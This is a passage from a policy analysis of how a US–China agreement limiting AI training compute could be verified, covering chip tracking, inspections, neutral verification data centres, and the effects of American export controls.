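The choice of threshold matters a great deal, and advocates of compute limits disagree on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four gave a number. The outright bans in those four start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A run finishing in 100 days would need 290 chips at the lowest threshold and 290,000 at the highest.

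A high threshold is easier to check but would miss important models. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would not have had to declare GPT-5 under a threshold of 10^26 operations, nor Moonshot Kimi K2.5 even under one of 10^25. American negotiators might object that a threshold of 10^25 would give China warning of American models and give the United States little in return. A threshold of 10^24 would cover both models, but 1,000 hidden chips could reach it in a month. In less than six months, the same chips could do as much computation as it took to train Kimi K2.5.

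### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Under a US–China agreement, they would have to do this at SMIC and Huawei as well as at the Taiwanese factories that supply Nvidia. Beijing would be reluctant to reveal how advanced its chipmakers are. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would check the other's factories.

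Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. Ruling out 29,000 hidden chips would require tracing more than 99.8% of the total. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

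Inspectors can visit declared data centres and check a random sample of serial numbers. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 29,000 of them elsewhere. A random sample of 100 from the list would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If the country has moved only 1,000, the same sample size would reveal this less than 10% of the time, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. Sampling the list cannot find chips that the country never declared.

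Satellites can look for large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look too large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10,000 chips, but acknowledge that this figure rests on this single analysis. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and expect a search for data centres to work only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

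Electricity records are also better for finding large data centres than small ones. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about that much power. The suspected country also holds the records, and it could falsify them or run a secret site on its own generators.

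These estimates all assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could put one underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP fall within that range, so satellites alone could not verify compliance even with a threshold that high.

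Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips and search for secret buildings as a backup. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres, install cameras and monitor the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. The technology exists, and they think a register and inspections could start within a year if governments agreed. A more discreet method is to have each chip answer signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure location checks are two to four years away.

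People are the other source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a large secret project would have many potential informers. Baker and colleagues propose confidential whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But the Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff and still hid its scale until a scientist defected. An AI project could also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the programming.

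### Working out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell an undeclared training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. The crudest solution is to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require this wherever inspectors could not otherwise be sure how the chips were being used, but it would be very expensive for a country that depends on AI services.

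A less drastic method is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each is two terabytes, whereas a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Sending one set of corrections over an outside link of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours, and sending 5,000 sets would take two and a half years. The groups could still answer questions in text, though they might not handle video well.

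This method also works better with a high threshold. A group of 128 chips working alone would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Developers are finding ways to compress the corrections or exchange them less often, which would make the slow links matter less. Scher and Thiergart still consider this one of the best options if governments need a method soon, because inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

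Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips draw, since training and inference produce different patterns. A government determined to cheat could disguise a training run by making it perhaps 20% slower, and would gladly accept the delay. The measurements would be more useful if inspectors could first examine the code for a permitted task, record how much power it uses, and then watch for departures from that pattern. It is still uncertain whether this would defeat a skilled adversary.

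The most thorough method is to account for all the chips' time. Operators log every job and save copies of the model as it develops. Inspectors then rerun random stretches of the logged work on other chips and check that the results nearly match. Even honest results can differ slightly because chips may add numbers in a different order. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 290 chips 100 days. A dishonest operator might still log work that never happened, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

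Even a small gap in this accounting could hide a secret run. Suppose inspectors can account for all but 5% of the work that 100,000 chips do in 100 days. The missing 5% is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below a threshold of 10^26 but 17 times a threshold of 10^24. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the work. Baker and colleagues therefore aim only to verify rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months.

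Recording devices on the network cables could make the logs more reliable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. The method produces raw evidence for later checks but does not address hidden clusters. The strongest recorders would monitor traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning the equipment around the chips.

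Chips could also provide evidence of their own use. Some have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's, and signs the result. Harack and colleagues think existing versions could be put to use quickly for an important share of AI computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that these versions would withstand attacks by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device, and Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 in its own secure-computing features and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

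### A data centre that returns only a verdict

Repeating a laboratory's work requires its code, data and model weights, which neither government would hand to the other. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments help to build and secure. It would work as follows:

1. While a training run is under way, the chips or the network recorders produce a digital fingerprint of the code and data.
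2. The laboratory later brings the real code and data to the neutral data centre. If the fingerprints match, these are the files that it used.
3. The neutral data centre repeats parts of the run and applies any other agreed tests.
4. Only the verdict, such as "declared correctly" or "not declared correctly", leaves the building.

Baker and colleagues describe how two governments that distrust each other could guard such a room. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, so that the other side couldn't rig the results. The inspected side would control the exits, block radio signals and check that only the verdict left the room. If the two countries inspected each other, they would need two such rooms or would have to agree on machines that both trusted.

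A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters at four bits each, or four trillion bits in total, so stealing the model through one verdict a day would take about 11 billion years. Smaller secrets are harder to protect, because a few well-chosen tests might reveal whether a laboratory uses a particular training technique. Both sides would have to review the tests beforehand or limit how many each could run.

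In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, Britain's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to test AI without exposing sensitive data. But those partners wanted the test to succeed. No one has built a data centre to withstand both American and Chinese intelligence agencies, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

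### How soon could the tools be ready?

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computation in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is deliberately conservative in some ways, since it assumes states can split training across small sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve rapidly. Baker and colleagues give no date. They describe six "layers" of verification, three technical and three based on people, and think each could eventually check compliance on its own.

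| Tool | State of development | Time estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, visits and counting | Exists | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | Exists | Under 2 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Satellite photographs | Exists, for large sites | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Exists, with uncertain results | Short notice (Baker and colleagues) |
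| Limits on connections between chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | No figure |
| Recorders and sensors outside the chips | Needs development | Perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues) |
| Secure location signals | Needs development | 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tamper-proof monitoring box fitted to a chip or server | Needs development | Under 2 years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
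| Secure monitoring built into new chips | Needs development | 3–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Repeating sampled work in a neutral data centre | Needs development | A few years (Harack and colleagues) |
| Telling training from inference by power use alone | Conjecture | None |
| Hiding all unrelated secrets from a hostile state | Conjecture | None |

The three teams agree more about the tools than about which to rely on. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access and argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues prefer hardware and cryptography, and think evidence from people is too unreliable to support an agreement on its own. Baker and colleagues rely on people for three of their six layers, but say it is unclear how effective those layers would be. The teams' agreement is also less independent than it looks, because Miles Brundage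 co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report as well as his own.

The estimates assume that governments fund the work, so they don't predict when the tools will arrive. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. Two years later, the public evidence of progress is mostly small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the firm's own project to repeat AI work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips fitted with network recorders. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100s that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes its successes and failures. Amodo thinks these tools deserve more support, but it has an interest in saying so because it builds them. A rack also holds far fewer than 29,000 chips,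 but open attempts to break the equipment provide evidence that the field has mostly lacked.

Combining verification methods helps if a cheating government cannot defeat them all in the same way. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%. If only three of them worked against a hidden data centre, that chance would fall to 66%. Real methods are never fully independent, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably also control what inspectors see.

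### Better algorithms, longer inference and military sites

Better algorithms make a fixed cap outdated and also make a secret training run easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 10,000 after about a year and a half, which is roughly where satellite detection starts to fail. After five years it would take about 900. Faster chips would lower these numbers further. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of a regime to break down, because inspectors can still monitor known chips one at a time however low the threshold falls.

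Governments could slow this decline by restricting research into more efficient algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions, and acknowledges that work on verification could also help evaders. Research needs far less equipment than a frontier training run, and people can take ideas with them when they leave a laboratory. Baker and colleagues do not expect any limit on a fixed ability to last indefinitely, but they think verification should give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. For a warning agreement like Daley's, a few years' notice might be enough.

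Computing power spent after training is another gap. A model trained below the threshold can solve harder problems if its owner lets it work for longer on each one, which involves no new training run to declare. The agreement could deal with this only by monitoring the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few closely guarded data centres and watching those, which wouldn't work for open-weight models. A developer could also train a model to just under the threshold and improve it later in a series of smaller runs. The agreement could deal with that by counting all the computation that has gone into a model, including computation on the earlier models it was built from.

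The market for chips specialised for inference has grown since 2024, according to the March 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's work and wants to stop the race to build more powerful AI. Such chips could make verification easier if they were useless for training. But existing ones are probably just inefficient at it, and a determined state might train AI on them anyway.

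Military sites may be the hardest to check. Exempting them from an agreement would let either government put 30,000 chips on an army base, but including them would bring inspectors into places where each side plans for war with the other. This is the trade-off between assurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman described for older weapons. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping large AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspecting a data centre doesn't reveal the equipment. They also raise the possibility of inspecting a data centre built into shipping containers and then moving it to an undisclosed location with monitors still attached.

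A fixed allowance of uninspected military chips might be a tolerable compromise under a high compute threshold. A thousand chips would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only a month to reach 10^24. But neither government would find the allowance generous, and each would suspect the other of exceeding it.

### Better monitoring is also better spying

Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. To check the size of a training run, monitors need to know how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same information shows how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis and where its bottlenecks are. Even a bare series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts a new experiment or how often its equipment breaks down. AI makes such inferences easier, and a government must also consider what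 future AI systems might extract from old records.

He describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict what monitors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore make agreement less likely if the inspected side fears the new intrusion more than the inspecting side values the extra certainty.

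Daley's remedy is to design systems that can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, a property he calls "filterability". The inspected government should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites experiments that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but regards the idea that a whole system could do this against a hostile state as conjecture.

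The neutral data centre is the best available answer to his argument, because it would let inspectors test sensitive files without taking them away. It would not hide the number and location of chips, which inspectors must know to search for missing ones. But some of that information is already public or within reach of intelligence agencies, so the extra exposure may be smaller than the loop suggests. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although those lists could have been used for targeting.

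The loop is weaker when an agreement requires less. A state that breaks Daley's rule by training a model in secret could have trained the same model openly under the rule. It therefore has less reason to cheat than it would under a cap, and the other side might accept a lower chance of catching it. Supporters of a cap would reply that a government that expects a secret lead to be decisive would never sign a warning agreement. Daley accepts this and limits his argument to rivals who expect any lead to be temporary.

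### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side expected to need some visits to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared that the visitors would spy. The two sides also disagreed on other points, including how the inspections would work. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

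Science could not settle whether three or seven inspections were enough. Opponents of the ban emphasised that a country could muffle a test by setting it off inside a huge underground cavity. Supporters replied that digging such a cavity in secret would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Both sides made technical arguments, but they disagreed about how much risk to accept. Better evidence did narrow the dispute. American negotiators had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections, and they reduced their demand partly because seismologists found that fewer Soviet earthquakes than expected could be mistaken for tests.

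Negotiators of an AI agreement would likewise have to decide whether a 70% chance of detecting an undeclared run within a month was adequate, or whether they needed 95% within a week. The answer depends on how much a cheat could gain. In the simple game discussed earlier, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating when the prize was modest, but a huge prize required about 96%. Experts who agree about the sensors can therefore still disagree about what is adequate, because they disagree about the size of the prize.

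Opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible. Daley proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who pays for the tests and have independent teams repeat them. Baker and colleagues suggest steps for handling doubtful evidence once an agreement is in force, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. These procedures would make it harder to reject an agreement on a vague suspicion, but a president or general secretary could still refuse to accept the remaining risk.

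Joint testing can begin before governments agree on any limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of testing and revision. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year for two decades, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would need less than one chip.

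## Do export controls help or hurt the chances of an agreement?

American export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad, have slowed Chinese AI companies by limiting their supply of chips. The controls could help bring about an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections or limits on AI, but so far it has relaxed them in return for money and minerals. The chip rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

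### A score for every chip

The Commerce Department gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting a different kind of arithmetic.

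Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips need one too if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is high enough. Otherwise a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, chips that score at least 2,400 are controlled if their density is 1.6 or more, while those that score between 1,600 and 2,400 are controlled only if it is 3.2 or more. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 2,368. Its density is about 2.9, so 32 more points would have brought it under control.

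| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Sales to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Possible with a licence |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Possible with a licence |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | Possible with a licence |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | Licence normally refused |

The score is a better guide to training than to inference. Chris McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that inference often depends more on how fast data can move on and off the chip. The H20 moves 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Nvidia could therefore sell China the H20, which had 15% of the H100's score but was still very good at answering users' questions.

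Nvidia had found a similar gap in the first rule, of October 2022, which covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data quickly with other chips. It slowed those connections and sold the slower chip as the H800 until the 2023 rule, which CSET explains dropped the test of connection speed. *IFP's The H20 Problem* reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which startled US policymakers in January 2025, were trained mostly on H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold freely.

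### Bans, sales and fees

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. After protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

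Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban. In July it reversed the decision, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip had been part of a trade deal involving Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden means of controlling or tracking it.

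On 8 December 2025, Trump went further and announced that he would allow sales of the H200 for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into law the following month in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau now considers licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000. An exporter's shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places.

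Few Chinese companies seem to have bought the H200, though the evidence is thin. It is mainly a remark by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip, reported in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but China's reluctance to buy the better H200 counts against that explanation. Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's market, and Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad.

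### Chips for rent

In 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. It was unclear whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented them out. *National Law Review's BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while many companies assumed such rentals were legal.

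A rule announced on 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A subsidiary counts as based in its parent's country. The bureau will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions.

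The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they report. The rule does not require a licence for computing that online shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, the control on model weights. A footnote explains that "SI" replaces "AI", a one-sentence definition that the September texts with China lack.

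Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which equals about 758 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would need a little over seven months to do as much computation as Kimi K2.5's training run. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit, so a Chinese company could apparently stay under it by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips would be useful for serving customers or running separate experiments, but not for one large training run.

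The bureau claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. But it had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies may challenge the new interpretation. It also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to ask for precise wording in any deal on chips, since the bureau has shown that it may reinterpret an old rule more strictly.

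### Fewer chips, with leaks

McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produced less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. He expects the share to fall to 1% by 2027, even if Huawei raises its output from 400,000 chips to two million. Doubling his assumptions about Huawei raises these figures to 5% and 2%. These are forecasts by a supporter of the controls, but he does not seem to have understated Huawei's output. His middle figure for 2026 is a million chips, more than the 750,000 that Kyle Chan later reported. Controls on manufacturing equipment probably contribute more to this gap with Nvidia than controls on finished chips. Without ASML's best machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has trouble making chips much better than Nvidia's A100 of 2020.

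The leaks are large compared with Chinese production. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. IFP puts the figure at two million, bought through shell companies. Smugglers also supplied finished Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some relabelled with the name of a fictitious company.

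Despite these leaks, China has far less computing power than the United States. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its main constraint. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could provide in any year before 2028 or 2029. The controls have therefore significantly reduced China's supply of chips, but so far they have had much less effect on the quality of its models.

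### Copying from answers

Distillation helps explain why the models are so close. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had trained their models on Claude's answers, which they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This accusation comes from a competitor and doesn't establish how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

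Chip controls do little to prevent distillation. If each of the 16 million answers were a thousand tokens long, training a model of Kimi K2.5's size on them would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/1,900 of the compute used in its original training run. Sixteen H100s could do it in less than a week. The developer still needs a good model to start with, and training one takes many more chips. The repealed control on weights would not have helped either, because distillation requires only the copied model's answers.

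American companies can close suspicious accounts, limit the number of requests or hide the model's intermediate reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and a copier can move to another company's model. If American companies shut out Chinese copiers, the gap in AI between the two countries would probably widen, which would give Washington more time but also Beijing more reason to refuse a freeze.

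### Minerals in return

China answered with controls of its own. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026). In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements, and it widened those controls in October. Car factories outside China soon ran short of magnets.

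China's export controls worked. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and Washington suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China suspended its October controls and, for American civilian buyers, its 2024 ban on exporting critical minerals. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military.

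The United States and China can now each hurt the other's industry within weeks, which is a little like the mutual vulnerability that supported some nuclear agreements. But this vulnerability is less stable, because both governments are trying to escape it. The United States is paying for new mines and refineries, and China for new chip factories. A government that expects to be less vulnerable in five years has a reason to delay a permanent agreement.

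### Slower, towards the same goals

Even if export controls slow China down, there is no sign that chip shortages have made Beijing more interested in limits on AI. It supported human control and risk assessment before the latest restrictions and still does, but it has not accepted a cap. The shortages have affected how China pursues its aims by encouraging efficient models, open weights and purchases from domestic chipmakers.

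The controls only partly caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, though critics often blame them for it. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first American rule on AI chips. But at that time, Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's products and had little reason to help Huawei improve its own. The controls gave Huawei customers who could not easily go elsewhere. Even if Washington lifted them, Beijing would probably still support Huawei, because it has learned that the United States may cut off its chip supply.

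### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Controls on the other three states are much broader and leave little room for bargaining. American companies can apply to sell H200s to China, but US policy is to refuse applications to sell similar chips to Russia, Iran or North Korea. The United States has an almost complete trade embargo on Iran and North Korea, and a 2017 UN resolution also bans exports of electrical equipment to North Korea. Since 2022, the United States and more than 30 other countries have restricted exports of a long list of goods to Russia, including simple electronics.

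Export controls seem to work better against large data centres than against small parts. There is no public evidence that Russia, Iran or North Korea has a cluster of tens of thousands of modern AI chips. Small electronics still get through, including the Nvidia modules in Russian drones. The Kyiv School of Economics, which follows this trade closely and has an obvious interest in stricter enforcement, found that Russia's imports of goods important to its weapons were only about 10% lower in 2023 than before the sanctions. Enforcement against North Korea has also weakened because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of sanctions experts in March 2024.

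The November rule adds little here because its threshold is about 758 H100s, while two servers are enough to run Kimi K2.5. Other sanctions have to prevent a Russian or Iranian company from renting those two servers. China could do more than the United States to stop the flow of small parts, because so many pass through Chinese traders. Washington would have to ask for this help while restricting China's own access to chips.

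### What chips could buy

Supporters argue that export controls preserve the American lead in AI, which gives the United States time to test its models carefully. A Chinese government close to overtaking the United States might also see little reason to negotiate. Both arguments depend on how the US government uses the lead. It has not promised to spend the time on safety or to stop extending the lead once it reaches a certain size.

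Licences also produce records that would be a good start for the register of chips inspectors need. Under the January rule, exporters have to tell the American government how many chips they want to send and who will use them, and the buyer has to screen remote customers. But only the American side has these records at the moment, and they cover few chips if China doesn't buy the chips on offer.

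The most direct argument that export controls help is that China wants them lifted and might give something in return. Events in 2025 support this, as Washington twice eased its controls in deals that restored supplies of rare earths. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in *The Straits Times*' "Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row" that stopping the spiral of export controls is "very important for China". But Washington has already traded some of its best offers for magnets and a 25% fee. It also kept chips out of the AI talks in September 2026, so Chinese negotiators could not have won relief from the controls there by accepting limits on AI.

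Rewarding China with chips for complying can make cheating harder to deter. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma from earlier, joint restraint is worth 4, secret cheating 5 and getting caught 2, so a one-in-three chance of detection deters cheating. If China also receives chips worth 1 for as long as it appears to comply, it has more to lose, and a one-in-four chance is enough. But chips also make cheating more productive. If they raise the gain from secret cheating by another 1, the required chance of detection rises to 40%, which is higher than the one in three needed without chips.

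A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs 29,000 H100s. An offer of that many chips would hardly be enough to persuade Beijing to open its laboratories. Any offer large enough to interest China would therefore probably be large enough to help it cheat, unless someone monitored the chips.

### What the controls damage

The controls also make American intentions look hostile. The day after the November rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Officials in Beijing who already suspect that AI safety is a pretext for holding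 China back will see the rule as evidence, because it restricts civilian companies as well as the army.

Yet the talks continued. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the announcement, and China extended its pause on the minerals ban the following week. Export controls and arms control can coexist, as they did during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to keep computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc. In the summer of 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold Moscow machines for making quieter submarine propellers. That December, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the treaty covered missiles rather than the embargoed goods, whereas inspectors of an AI agreement would have to count the same chips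 that China wants to buy.

A separate Chinese supply chain is therefore the more serious problem. Outsiders know roughly how many chips Nvidia makes, but McGuire had to choose among estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips. TSMC's illicit production adds to the uncertainty. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two pieces of silicon, so three million pieces would be enough for up to 1.5 million of these chips if Huawei could find the memory. DeepSeek found that a 910C has about 60% of an H100's performance, so a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 48,000 of them, and these estimates could easily be off by that many.

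China would have built some of this supply chain without the controls, and the controls on equipment keep it small. Overall, the controls probably leave China with fewer chips, but with a larger share that outsiders don't know about. That suits a government that wants to stay ahead, but it is a bad trade-off for one that wants a cap on training, because inspectors have to account for nearly every chip.

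Critics also object that export controls leave the two countries without common hardware. If laboratories in both countries used Nvidia chips, inspectors could repeat sampled work on identical machines and use the same security features. With Huawei chips, they would need a second set of equipment and have to trust a Chinese manufacturer. But Beijing did not trust Nvidia either. It raised questions about the H20 after proposals in Congress to make exported chips report their location, one of the tools that verification researchers recommend. Recorders outside the chips, which both sides could build and inspect together, would reduce the need to trust either manufacturer.

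### Chips that Washington could take back

Rented computing power might be a better thing to trade than chips shipped to China. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore can see how many chips a Chinese customer uses, let inspectors in and switch the service off if the customer breaks the rules, while an H200 shipped to Shanghai can't easily be recovered. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so some of the reporting needed to monitor such a deal may soon exist.

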